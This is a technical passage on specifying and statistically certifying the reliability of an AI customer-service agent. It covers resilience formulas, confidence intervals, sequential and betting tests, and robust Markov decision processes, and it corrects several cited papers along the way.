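$R_{k,d}$ requires that, after a violation of φ, the system return to compliance within k steps and then stay compliant for d steps. Chen and colleagues explain that the familiar pattern "every violation leads to compliance" isn't enough, because it doesn't require the compliance to last. $R_{k,d}$ also counts only the first recovery, unlike the formula "within k steps, a compliant stretch of length d begins", which accepts a system that recovers briefly, fails again and then recovers for d steps.

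To apply this to every lapse in a session, the company can require

$$G\,\big(\neg\varphi \Rightarrow R_{k,d}(\varphi)\big).$$

The alternating agent fails when d is 2 or more because its recoveries last only one turn. Over a long session, at most about k/(k + d) of turns can be deviant, which is one in ten when k = 1 and d = 9.

The condition $\neg\varphi$ in front is necessary. Chen and colleagues read "always $R_{k,d}(\varphi)$" as applying the requirement to every recovery, but when $d \geq 2$, the formula also fails on the last compliant turn before any new lapse. It would therefore reject an agent that gave one rude reply in an otherwise perfect session.

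Durability is a demanding requirement for the agent in the three-state model. With d = 5, the probability that a recovery lasts long enough is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. About one recovery in nine therefore fails however long the deadline k is, unless the session ends first. To reduce these failures, the company would have to make lapses rarer.

Chen and colleagues also score how well a run meets both requirements, using a pair of numbers. The first is how much earlier than the deadline the system recovered, and the second is how much longer than d it stayed compliant. They keep the numbers separate because neither requirement obviously matters more. For example, neither (2, 5) nor (3, 3) beats the other, because the first is better on durability and the second is better on speed. However, (1, 1) beats (−2, 3), because the second system missed its deadline.

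In a test of the scores on a simulated 130-second drone flight, with k and d both set to four seconds, the drone repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building while spiralling upwards with its load. Its slowest recovery took 4.25 seconds, a quarter of a second past the deadline. Moving "always" inside the resilience formula changes the measurement to how long the drone took to reach a point after which it never came too close again, which was 77.3 seconds.

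The end of a run also makes durability harder to measure. The drone never exceeded its height limit of 120 metres, but its worst height score was (4, −4) because at the final instant it had no flight time left to show four more seconds of compliance. When a formula extends past the end of a run, Chen and colleagues repeat the last value, which they acknowledge can overstate recovery or durability. A company whose agent recovers on turn 99 has to decide whether to assume the recovery would have lasted.

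Fast recovery and lasting compliance can conflict. A follow-up paper on control, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022), describes a car that has left its lane. Steering back sharply ends the violation quickly but may carry the car out of the lane again, while a gentler correction takes longer but keeps the car in its lane. A specification with only a recovery deadline favours the sharp correction.

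Counting failures can also catch the alternating agent. Engineers who design real-time control software use weakly-hard constraints, which *SAW* (2020) describes as allowing at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive executions of a task. A limit of two rude replies in any ten turns would rule out the alternating agent, but it would permit rude replies on turns 1 and 3, which a durability of eight turns would not. *SAW* also computes starting states from which the physical system stays safe despite the permitted misses, so an engineer can justify the choice of m and K. This is hard to reproduce for conversation, because nobody has a comparable calculation for how many rude replies a customer will tolerate.

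Counting events over a window takes more memory than checking a simple deadline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, notes that ordinary temporal logic over past events can express "an alarm fires within k steps" but cannot directly express a limit on a rate over a rolling window. To check such a limit, a monitor has to encode the window's contents as a finite set of states or use a language that can do arithmetic.

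Bhardwaj's claim to novelty should be read narrowly. Bhardwaj says that k is, to the author's knowledge, the first bounded recovery horizon to be an explicit parameter in a definition of contract satisfaction. That may be true of contract definitions, but recovery deadlines are much older. PCTL already had a bounded "eventually" in 1994, and Bhardwaj's own translation uses it. Chen and colleagues made the recovery deadline an explicit parameter in 2022 and added durability, which the (p, δ, k) definition lacks. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) cites recoverability and durability as two important resilience properties. Bhardwaj's new contribution is combining a recovery deadline with a probability bound and a tolerated share of broken rules.

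### How much recovery helps

Bhardwaj supports the definition with a lemma about long sessions. Let q be the probability that the agent complies on any given turn, independently of other turns, and let r be the probability that it recovers in time after a violation. Without recovery, the agent complies throughout the session with probability $q^T$. With recovery, the probability that it repairs every violation is at least

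$$1 - T(1-q)(1-r).$$

A given turn produces an unrepaired violation with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), so by the union bound, the probability of at least one such violation in T turns is at most T(1 − q)(1 − r). For q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, this is 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the probability of no unrepaired violations is at least 95%. Without recovery, the probability of no violations is the 36.6% found earlier for independent turns.

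Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. If unrepaired violations occur independently, the exact probability is $(1 - 0.0005)^T$, which still decays exponentially, at about one-twentieth of the original rate.

| Turns | No violation at all | Every violation repaired: linear bound | Every violation repaired: exact, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
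| 100 | 36.6% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| 2,000 | practically 0% | 0% | 36.8% |

The agent with recovery does about as well at 2,000 turns as the agent without it does at 100. The linear bound is still useful because it holds even if unrepaired violations depend on one another. The bound is exact if no session can have more than one unrepaired violation.

The lemma assumes that a violation on the last turn has the usual 95% chance of repair, but the definition it supports gives such a violation no chance of repair. With k = 1, counting the last turn correctly lowers the bound to 1 − 99 × 0.0005 − 0.01, or 94.05%, so the example agent is no longer guaranteed to meet a 95% requirement.

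Comparing 36.6% with 95% also exaggerates what the recovery mechanism achieves, because the first figure is the probability of no violation at all, while the second allows violations that the agent repairs. If turns are independent and 99% compliant, the turn after a violation is compliant 99% of the time even without the mechanism. With k = 1, such an agent would therefore meet the soft condition in 98% of sessions.

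A recovery mechanism matters when lapses tend to persist, for example when a rude reply provokes the customer and makes another rude reply more likely. Turns are then not independent, so the lemma's figure for an agent without recovery does not apply. To measure the mechanism's effect, the company would have to run sessions with and without it and judge both by the same deadline.

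## Deciding from a finite number of runs

Statistical model checking decides from a sample of passed and failed runs whether the pass probability is at least p. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, point out that the system only has to be executable and doesn't have to be a Markov chain.

Each run must end in a verdict, as a 100-turn session always does. The policy must also be fixed, because a simulator can't sample a choice that has no probability. Nested PCTL formulas are harder to check because nobody can tell from one session whether every turn had a 99% chance of staying clean. The analyst would have to restart the agent many times from the same point in a conversation. Legay and Delahaye warn that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nested tests, and that the known error bounds for these tests apply only to Markov systems.

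### From a pass rate to a bound

Let θ be the agent's unknown true pass probability, and let $\hat\theta$ be the share of passes in n independent runs. The company logged 294 passes in 300 runs, so $\hat\theta$ = 294/300 = 0.98. It wants to know how far below 0.98 the true value could plausibly be.

The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, gives an answer that holds for every θ. Let X be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any s > 0, applying Markov's inequality to $e^{sn(\hat\theta-\theta)}$ gives

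$$P(\hat\theta - \theta \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\big(E[e^{s(X-\theta)}]\big)^n.$$

Because X lies between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The choice s = 4ε then makes the whole expression as small as possible:

$$P(\hat\theta - \theta \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. To estimate θ within ε at confidence level γ, the two error probabilities together must not exceed 1 − γ, so

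$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big(2/(1-\gamma)\big)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a precision of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs.

The Clopper–Pearson interval needs fewer because it uses the binomial distribution itself. With m passes in n runs, the interval is

$$\Big[B\big(\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2};\, m,\, n-m+1\big),\; B\big(\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2};\, m+1,\, n-m\big)\Big],$$

where B(u; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has probability u. The interval is widest when half the runs pass, and even then 9,701 runs are enough for a precision of 0.01, as Budde and colleagues calculate. They recommend it over the Okamoto bound for estimating any probability.

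The company only needs a lower bound, so it can put the whole 5% error on one side. Okamoto's ε for 300 runs is then 0.071, and the lower bound is about 0.91, too low to certify 0.95. The exact lower bound is about 0.96, which is high enough. An agent with exactly 95% clean sessions would produce six or fewer violations in 300 sessions only 0.66% of the time, so six violations are strong evidence that more than 95% of the agent's sessions are clean.

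With 300 sessions, the company could have accepted up to eight violations. An agent whose true rate of clean sessions is exactly 95% would pass that test 3.4% of the time, or 6.5% if the limit were nine. The rule protects customers better than it protects good agents, since an agent with a true rate of 98% fails 15% of the time, and one at 96%, which also meets the requirement, fails 85% of the time.

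In this certificate, the 95% bound p concerns the agent's behaviour, and the 95% confidence level concerns the test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses this difference and lists the assumptions behind a simple pass/fail count: test sessions that resemble real use, accurate judging, independent runs and an unchanged system. A failure of any one of these can invalidate the company's result. If the judge catches only half of all violations, the 300 sessions contained about twelve violations, and the exact test would no longer certify 0.95. If the sessions came from 30 customers with ten near-identical sessions each, the company has closer to 30 observations than 300, and even 30 passes out of 30 would be too few to certify 0.95.

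### Intervals that miss too often

Many tools use intervals that are less reliable than either of these. The textbook Wald interval is $\hat\theta \pm z\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If all 300 sessions are clean, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. An agent that violates the rule in one session per thousand produces 300 clean sessions 74% of the time, so for this agent the nominal 95% interval contains the true value at most 26% of the time.

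Budde and colleagues also reject the Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, which reach their stated confidence level only on average. A corrected version of the Wilson interval still falls short at high confidence levels when θ is near 0 or 1, where most reliability requirements lie.

Budde and colleagues survey the default methods of eleven tools for statistical model checking. Eight of the tools let the user fix the sample size in advance, and five of those use a sound method for it. Three of the five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user asks for a precision and the tool decides how many runs to make, only two of ten tools use a sound method. An earlier version of Budde and colleagues' own tool is among the unsound ones. A common fault is to recompute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with the Clopper–Pearson interval,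 because the width depends on the passes seen so far, so the stopping time favours some results over others.

Averages are harder to estimate than pass probabilities. In one experiment, a nominal 95% interval for a mean reward contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. The reward came almost entirely from a rare event that occurred in roughly one run in 1,000, and each sample had 500 runs. About 61% of such samples don't contain the event, and their intervals lie far below the true mean. A company that estimates its average loss per session faces the same problem if most of the loss comes from a few enormous refunds. The analyst can compute a sound interval if the largest possible loss is known, for example because the payment system caps refunds.

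### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Runs of a language-model agent can be expensive, so a test that can stop early is attractive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a framework for testing such agents, estimates that running 50 test scenarios 100 times each would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars, assuming 5 to 15 dollars per complex run.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two values of θ, a low one, $p_0$, and a high one, $p_1$. The band between them is the indifference region. The test needs this band because no finite sample can reliably distinguish an agent with 95% clean sessions from one with 94.99%. Legay and Delahaye accept either answer when θ lies in the region. In *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019) instead assume that θ lies outside it. The first approach is safer for the company, which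 can't check that assumption.

The test keeps a running number, the evidence, which starts at 1. After every run, it multiplies the evidence by how much more probable the result is under $p_1$ than under $p_0$. With $p_0$ = 0.85 and $p_1$ = 0.95:

- a pass multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.85 = 1.118;
- a fail multiplies it by 0.05/0.15 = 0.333.

The test certifies the agent when the evidence rises to an upper limit and rejects it when the evidence falls to a lower limit. If the upper limit is 20, the test certifies an agent after 27 straight passes. Each failure cancels the evidence from almost ten passes.

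Let α be the false-certification rate the company will accept, and β the rate it will accept of wrongly rejecting a good agent. Wald's standard limits are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), or 19 and 0.053 if both rates are 5%. These limits are approximate and guarantee only that the false-certification rate is at most α/(1 − β), here 5.3%. Raising the upper limit to 1/α = 20 lowers this bound to 5%. Legay and Delahaye cite an example with intended error rates of 20% and 10%, where the guaranteed maximums were 22.2% and 12.5% but the simulated rates were only 17.5% and 8.2%. The printed text of their overview swaps the two decisions, so anyone who implements the test from it should check the direction of the limits.

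Bhardwaj and colleagues put the average length of the sequential test at roughly 58 sessions for the 0.85–0.95 region with 5% error rates, against 184 for the Okamoto bound. This comparison overstates the benefit of sequential testing, because 184 sessions would estimate θ to within 0.1 whatever its value, which is more than the company needs. The smallest exact plan that separates 0.85 from 0.95 with 5% error rates has 93 sessions, of which at most eight may fail. The sequential test still needs over a third fewer sessions than this plan on average.

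Passing this test only rules out pass probabilities of 0.85 or less, so it doesn't certify the 95% requirement. An agent with 92% clean sessions would usually pass. To certify 0.95, the company has to set the lower edge of the region to that value, for example with $p_0$ = 0.95 and $p_1$ = 0.98. A pass then multiplies the evidence by only 1.032 and a fail by 0.4, so certification takes at least 97 clean sessions. An agent with 98% clean sessions needs about 245 sessions on average.

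### Looking at the results as they arrive

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose the company instead checks its exact one-sided bound after 59, 93 and 124 sessions, and certifies the agent as soon as the bound exceeds 0.95. This allows no violations at the first look, one at the second and two at the third. Each look alone has an error rate just under 5%. But for an agent whose true reliability is exactly 95%, the chance of having been certified rises from 4.8% after the first look to 7.5% after the second and 9.3% after the third. If the company keeps looking indefinitely, a false certificate eventually becomes almost certain. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) identifies this with p-hacking, the practice of analysing data until a significant result turns up.

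A betting test avoids the problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and, before each session, stakes part of it on a clean outcome at odds that would be fair if θ were $p_0$. With $y_r$ = 1 for a clean session and 0 otherwise, the gambler's wealth after R sessions is

$$E_R = \prod_{r=1}^{R} \big(1 + \lambda_r (y_r - p_0)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_r < 1/p_0.$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_r$, may depend on earlier sessions but not on the current one. If the agent is no better than $p_0$, no betting strategy gives the gambler an expected profit. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would make a profit on average. This bound is Ville's inequality. The company can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every session, stop whenever it likes and certify the agent if wealth has reached 1/α. *Adaptive auditing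 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same guarantee for auditors who also choose their next test case based on earlier results.

Wald's test turns out to be one particular bet. With

$$\lambda = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0(1 - p_0)},$$

the betting factors for a pass and a fail are exactly Wald's. For 0.85 and 0.95, λ is 0.784, and the factors are again 1.118 and 0.333. For 0.95 and 0.98, λ is 0.632, and the company's log of 294 passes and six fails brings the evidence to 38, in whatever order they came. If the company fixed this bet before the first session, it can certify the agent even if somebody watched the results all along. This freedom has a price. At session 300, the betting test tolerates six violations, while the fixed plan tolerates eight.

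The hypothesis that the test rejects is slightly unusual. Bhardwaj and colleagues state it as

$$E[\,y_r \mid y_1, \dots, y_{r-1}\,] \le p_0 \quad \text{for every } r,$$

meaning that at no point, given the results so far, does the next session have more than a $p_0$ chance of being clean. They describe the test as free of any independence assumption, which is true for this hypothesis. It is stricter than the statement that each session, taken alone, is clean with probability at most $p_0$. In their counterexample, $p_0$ is 0.5 and every result copies a single coin toss. Each session passes half the time, but if the first one passes, so do all the others, and with λ = 1 eight passes bring the evidence to 25.6. The test therefore issues a certificate with probability 0.5.

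For the company, a certificate therefore shows that the agent exceeded $p_0$ at some stage of the test, possibly because of a long run of easy customers. The certificate also stays valid if the agent later deteriorates. In one check of their software, Bhardwaj and colleagues let a simulated process reach the limit at mission 14 and then added 340 consecutive failures. The certificate remained in force, which is mathematically correct because Ville's inequality concerns whether the evidence ever reaches the limit. To detect a decline, the company needs a second test that bets on violations.

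They also measured the error rate by simulating 8,000 sequences of 500 missions with a true pass probability of $p_0 = 0.8$. For each of six bet sizes, at most 4.71% of the sequences ever reached the limit, below the permitted 5%. The theorem guarantees this for every valid bet, so the experiment mainly shows that the software implements the theorem correctly.

Their figures for delay are less useful because they come from the same sequences, in which the agent doesn't deserve a certificate, and so measure how quickly false certificates appear. They conclude that a poor bet slows detection by a factor of 28, because the mean time to certification ranged from 14.6 missions for the largest bet to 403.9 for the smallest. For an agent that passes 90% of missions, a direct calculation gives an average of about 82 missions with the best of the six bets and about 256 with the smallest. The largest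 bet is the worst choice for this agent, because one failure removes 99% of the accumulated evidence. It would certify the agent mainly when the first 14 missions all pass, which happens 23% of the time.

If the company doesn't know how good its agent is, it can split the initial dollar among several bet sizes and add up the results. With three equal shares, the best bet has to multiply its share by 60 instead of 20, which takes some extra sessions, but the guarantee still holds. Betting can also test a model instead of a pass rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses it to check whether observed behaviour fits a model that gives each transition probability as a range.

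### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A test that can only pass or fail forces a decision even when the sample is too small, so AgentAssay adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". It computes a 95% Wilson interval for the pass probability. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, with a threshold of 85% and an observed pass rate of 90%, 50 or 100 runs are inconclusive, while 200 runs give a pass. A suite of scenarios fails if any scenario fails, and passes only if all of them pass.

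The third verdict, "inconclusive", is a good idea, and any sound interval supports it. The Wilson interval is a questionable choice because Budde and colleagues list it as unsound, though the choice makes almost no difference in the example with 200 runs. The exact interval starts just below 0.85, so it would make the verdict inconclusive, but an agent at exactly 0.85 would wrongly pass AgentAssay's test only 2.5% of the time.

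Strict thresholds are a bigger problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.999 and one of 100 runs fails. The upper end of the Wilson interval is 0.998, which is below the threshold, so the verdict is "fail". But an agent that meets the threshold exactly has at least one failure in 100 runs 9.5% of the time, almost twice AgentAssay's stated 5% error rate for wrongful fails. The exact interval would correctly leave the result undecided.

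AgentAssay also offers Wald's test and places the indifference region below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90 and a region 0.10 wide, a pass therefore rules out only agents at 0.80 or worse. Bhardwaj reports that the test takes an average of 52 runs for an agent at 0.90 and 34 for one at 0.80, compared with 109 for a fixed sample. The paper's own formulas give about 54 runs in both cases and 190 for the fixed sample. The test does save runs, but a team planning its budget should recalculate how many.

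### Failures too rare to observe

The number of runs grows quickly as the bound approaches 1. If an agent's pass probability is exactly p, it passes n runs in a row with probability $p^n$. A perfect record therefore certifies the bound p at 95% confidence once $p^n \le 0.05$, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p} \approx \frac{3}{1-p}.$$

| Bound p | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
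|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The company has to choose the permitted number of failures before it starts. At 5 to 15 dollars per run, certifying the last bound would cost at least 150,000 dollars.

Safety engineers met this limit long before language models existed. A requirement for a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour prompted the best-known paper on the subject, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Confirming it takes the three billion failure-free hours mentioned earlier, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that no method then available could validate such a requirement for complex software. Splitting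 the software into parts doesn't help unless the analyst also knows how often the parts fail together. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A Bayesian assessor can add other evidence, such as a long record of similar software, in the form of a prior distribution over the failure probability. How much this helps depends on the prior. Suppose an assessor regards every failure probability as equally likely at first. After k successes and no failures, the probability that the next m demands all succeed is then

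$$\frac{k+1}{k+m+1}.$$

With a uniform prior on the failure probability, 4,602 successes justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who states only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges. They take these probabilities from the uniform prior, then use the least favourable prior that fits them. The same claim now needs about 39,000 to 47,000 successes, depending on the ranges. The uniform prior therefore cuts the required number of successes by roughly nine-tenths, but this reduction depends on details of the prior that the assessor might not be able to defend.

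The difference is greater after a failure. With the uniform prior, one failure raises the total to 9,229 demands, while with some choices of ranges in the cautious version, no number of later successes can restore the claim. Salako and Muhammad agree with the older literature that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible, but add that Bayesian inference can help if someone can justify prior beliefs strong enough to provide much of the support for the claim.

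Looking for bugs is no substitute for these numbers, because the number of bugs repaired is a poor guide to how often customers will see a failure. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

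Targeting difficult cases can still reduce the number of runs needed if the analyst corrects for how often such cases occur. Suppose the refund agent can break its rule only when a customer asks for too much, and the company knows that this happens in at most 4% of sessions. If the company tests 299 such sessions and all are clean, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% among such sessions and therefore below 0.04% over all sessions. With randomly chosen sessions, it would need 7,488, all clean, to support the same claim.

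## When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Counting clean sessions shows how one agent performed under one policy. An analyst needs a model to compare policies or to predict sessions longer than those in the log. The model's transition probabilities are usually estimates. Robust verification replaces each estimate with a range and checks whether the requirement holds for every value in that range.

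### How a small error flips a verdict

In the two-state refund chain, a session is clean with probability $(1-q)^T$. The slope of this function in $q$ is $-T(1-q)^{T-1}$, which is about −95 near the 95% bound when $T$ is 100. An error of 0.0001 in the per-turn violation probability $q$ therefore changes the probability of a clean session by almost one percentage point. With 1,000-turn sessions and the same bound, the slope is ten times as steep. A formula with a sharp threshold is true at 95.01% and false at 94.99%, so its truth value doesn't show how close the probability is to the bound.

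Small errors in the transition probabilities can affect the result more when there is no time limit. At each step, the slow process described earlier succeeds with probability 0.0000005 and fails with the same probability, so it eventually succeeds half the time. If the true success probability per step is 0.000001, it eventually succeeds two-thirds of the time.

The probability that a property holds can even jump when a transition probability changes only slightly. Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský (2022) give an example in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, with a state that the system may or may not be able to leave. If the probability of leaving is zero, half the runs get stuck there and the property holds with probability 0.5, but if the probability of leaving is positive, however small, the property holds with probability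 1.

### One requirement, many models

An interval MDP sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. The uncertainty set contains every choice of probabilities that stays within these bounds and sums to one for each state and action. A robust MDP can also use other uncertainty sets, such as all distributions within a given total distance of an estimate, or a short list of candidate models.

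For a fixed policy π and uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, "φ holds with probability at least p" now means

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \Pr\nolimits_{P}^{\pi}(\varphi) \ge p.$$

To find out whether the agent can meet the requirement, the analyst looks for the policy with the highest minimum probability of meeting it across the models in the set. Using the maximum instead gives the best case. If the best case is below p, every model in the set fails the requirement. If p lies between the worst and best cases, the ranges are too wide to settle the question, and the company needs more data.

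### Robust value iteration

The algorithm is the earlier backward recursion with an extra step. Let $x_n(s)$ be the guaranteed probability of avoiding a breach for n more turns from state s. Then

$$x_n(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{P(s,a) \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{n-1}(s').$$

In each pass, the adversary first chooses the worst permitted probabilities for every state and action. The policy then takes the action whose worst case is best.

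For intervals, the adversary's step can be computed without general optimisation software. Suilen and colleagues describe a procedure that sorts the successor states from worst to best and assigns each its lower-bound probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst successor, up to its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on until none is left.

Suppose the company knows only these ranges for the three-state model of the refund agent:

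| From | to compliant | to soft violation | to hard breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| compliant | 0.95–0.98 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.0001–0.0004 |
| soft violation | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.001–0.004 |

From the compliant state, the lower bounds add up to 0.9701, which leaves 0.0299 to assign. A breach is the worst successor, so it gets 0.0003 first, which raises it to its maximum of 0.0004. A soft violation is next and gets the remaining 0.0296, which raises it to 0.0496. Compliance stays at its lower bound of 0.95. From the soft-violation state, the same procedure gives 0.7 for compliance, 0.296 for a soft violation and 0.004 for a breach.

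With one turn left, the worst-case probability of avoiding a breach is therefore 0.9996 from the compliant state and 0.996 from the soft-violation state. With two turns left, the probability from the compliant state is 0.95 × 0.9996 + 0.0496 × 0.996, or about 0.9990. With 100 turns left, it is about 0.939, so the company can't certify the agent. The earlier calculation used a single model inside these ranges, with breach risks of 0.0002 and 0.002, and gave 0.974.

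This model has only one action per state, so there was no choice of policy. When there is a choice, the robust policy can differ from the one that is best under the estimates. Suppose an established refund procedure has a violation probability between 0.0003 and 0.0005 per turn. A new procedure has a lower estimate, 0.0002, but the company has tried it so rarely that the range is 0.00005 to 0.0009. The new procedure gives 98.0% clean sessions if its estimate is correct, but only 91.4% in the worst case. The established one gives at least 95.1%, so robust value iteration picks it.

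### What the adversary may combine

The formula minimises separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the adversary's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices for others, an assumption known as (s, a)-rectangularity. Interval MDPs satisfy it by definition, but the uncertainty in the real system may not.

Suppose each session has 50 turns about billing and 50 about returns. The violation probability for each topic lies between 0.0001 and 0.0007, and the company knows that the two always add up to 0.0008, because tuning the agent for one topic makes it worse at the other. In the true worst case, 96.1% of sessions are clean. A rectangular uncertainty set leaves out this link, so its worst case uses 0.0007 for both topics and gives 93.2%. The set contains every possible pair of probabilities plus some impossible ones, so a pass is still valid, but a failure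 may be a false alarm.

Keeping such links makes the problem much harder. For general uncertainty sets, computing the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes. A compromise, s-rectangularity, allows links between actions in the same state but not between states. It normally assumes that the adversary chooses without seeing the agent's latest action. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if its action is hidden, but only 55 if the adversary sees it first.

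The adversary can be modeled as fixing the probabilities once or as free to change them at every step. Fixing them once suits a system with constant but unknown probabilities, while letting them change suits a model in which one state stands for many real situations, each with its own probabilities. Weininger and colleagues prove that both assumptions give the same optimum in interval MDPs for a large class of properties of infinite runs.

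The result doesn't always carry over to requirements with a deadline. Suppose that on each turn a session has a 50% chance of taking a dangerous path, and the adversary decides whether it is the fast one or the slow one. The fast path leads to a breach on the next turn half the time and is otherwise safe permanently. The slow path always leads to a breach, but only after two more turns. Over three turns, an adversary that must commit to one path can reduce the chance of a clean session to 50%. An adversary that may switch can reduce it to 37.5% by using the slow path on the first turn and the fast path afterwards. Robust value iteration computes the lower figure, so its guarantee holds whether or not the adversary may switch. For the refund chain the two figures are equal, because the highest violation probability is the worst choice on every turn.

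### The refund agent under uncertainty

The company's log contains six violating turns in 30,000. The exact 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the violation probability runs from roughly 0.00007 to 0.00044 per turn. At the upper end, the probability of a clean 100-turn session is about 0.957, so the agent meets the 95% requirement throughout this interval.

The requirement allows a violation probability of at most $1 - 0.95^{1/100}$, or about 0.00051, per turn, so the margin is thin. With eight violating turns in the log instead of six, the upper end of the interval would be 0.00053 and the worst case would be 0.949, just below the required 0.95.

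This calculation assumes that each turn has the same violation probability, whatever happened earlier in the session and whoever the customer is. The step from turns to sessions hardly depends on this assumption. If the average violation probability is at most 0.000435 per turn, the union bound guarantees that at least 95.6% of sessions are clean, even if turns influence one another. The interval does depend on the assumption, and should be wider if violations cluster, for example because one misleading policy document causes several. The six violations occurred in six different sessions, which is mildly reassuring, but six are too few to rule out clustering.

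The calculation also assumes that future turns resemble the logged ones. If the company deploys the agent in the holiday season, when more customers press for large refunds, and the violation probability rises to 0.0006, only 94.2% of sessions are clean and the agent fails. The interval doesn't account for this change because it reflects only the uncertainty from limited data about the old conditions. The company could widen the range to include foreseeable changes, but a range that reaches 0.0006 has a worst case of 94.2%, so the company would have to improve the agent before certifying it.

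### Learning the intervals from data

In a larger model, the analyst counts how often each action was taken in each state and how often each successor followed, then computes a confidence interval for each unknown transition probability. The final guarantee requires all the intervals to contain their true probabilities simultaneously.

The usual method is to divide the permitted error. With m unknown transitions and a false-certification rate of α, each interval may miss with probability α/m, and by the union bound the chance that any of them misses is at most α. If an action was tried N times in a state, Hoeffding's inequality then gives each interval a half-width of

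$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

For 10,000 trials and α = 5%, the width is 0.014 for a single transition and 0.023 for each of 1,000 transitions. It grows slowly with the number of transitions, m, because m is inside a logarithm.

Even this modest widening can change the verdict near a sharp threshold. If the refund violation is one of 20 unknown transitions, its interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%. With the same log, its upper end rises to 0.00059, the worst case falls to 94.3%, and the agent fails.

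The type of interval matters even more for rare events. The width of a Hoeffding interval does not depend on how rare violations are. With 30,000 turns, its half-width is about 0.008, forty times the estimated violation probability, so the guarantee for 100-turn sessions would be only 45%.

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, turned this into a loop that can stop at any time. The program starts with very wide intervals and computes a robust policy and its guarantee. If the guarantee is too low, the program collects more runs, using a policy that assumes the most favourable probabilities to explore promising routes. It then updates the intervals and recomputes the robust policy and guarantee.

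The printed formula for combining confidence levels needs correcting because it divides the half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error probability. This makes the intervals narrower as the model grows. In the example with 1,000 transitions, the half-width would be 0.000014 after 10,000 trials, far smaller than ordinary sampling error.

Suilen and colleagues also proposed Bayesian intervals that can widen again when new data contradict them. They compared these with Hoeffding intervals, single best estimates and an established reinforcement-learning algorithm, UCRL2, on small problems such as a slippery grid and a betting game, repeating each experiment 100 times. The Bayesian intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy on every problem. On a chain of 30 states, all three interval methods temporarily chose wrong actions. The Bayesian and Hoeffding methods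 recovered within about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. Single best estimates often overstated how well the policy would perform, an error that guarantees are supposed to prevent.

In another test on the chain, the researchers swapped the transition probabilities partway through. Only the Bayesian intervals led to the optimal policy both before and after the change. The researchers left out the Hoeffding intervals because such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying distribution changes. But the Bayesian intervals have no comparable guarantee after a limited number of runs, and they too were occasionally overoptimistic.

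### Robots and other continuous systems

Most recent work applies interval MDPs to machines whose position and speed vary continuously. The analyst divides the possible states into cells and treats each cell as one state. The interval for a transition has to cover the probability from every starting point in the cell, so it has some width even if the analyst knows the physics exactly.

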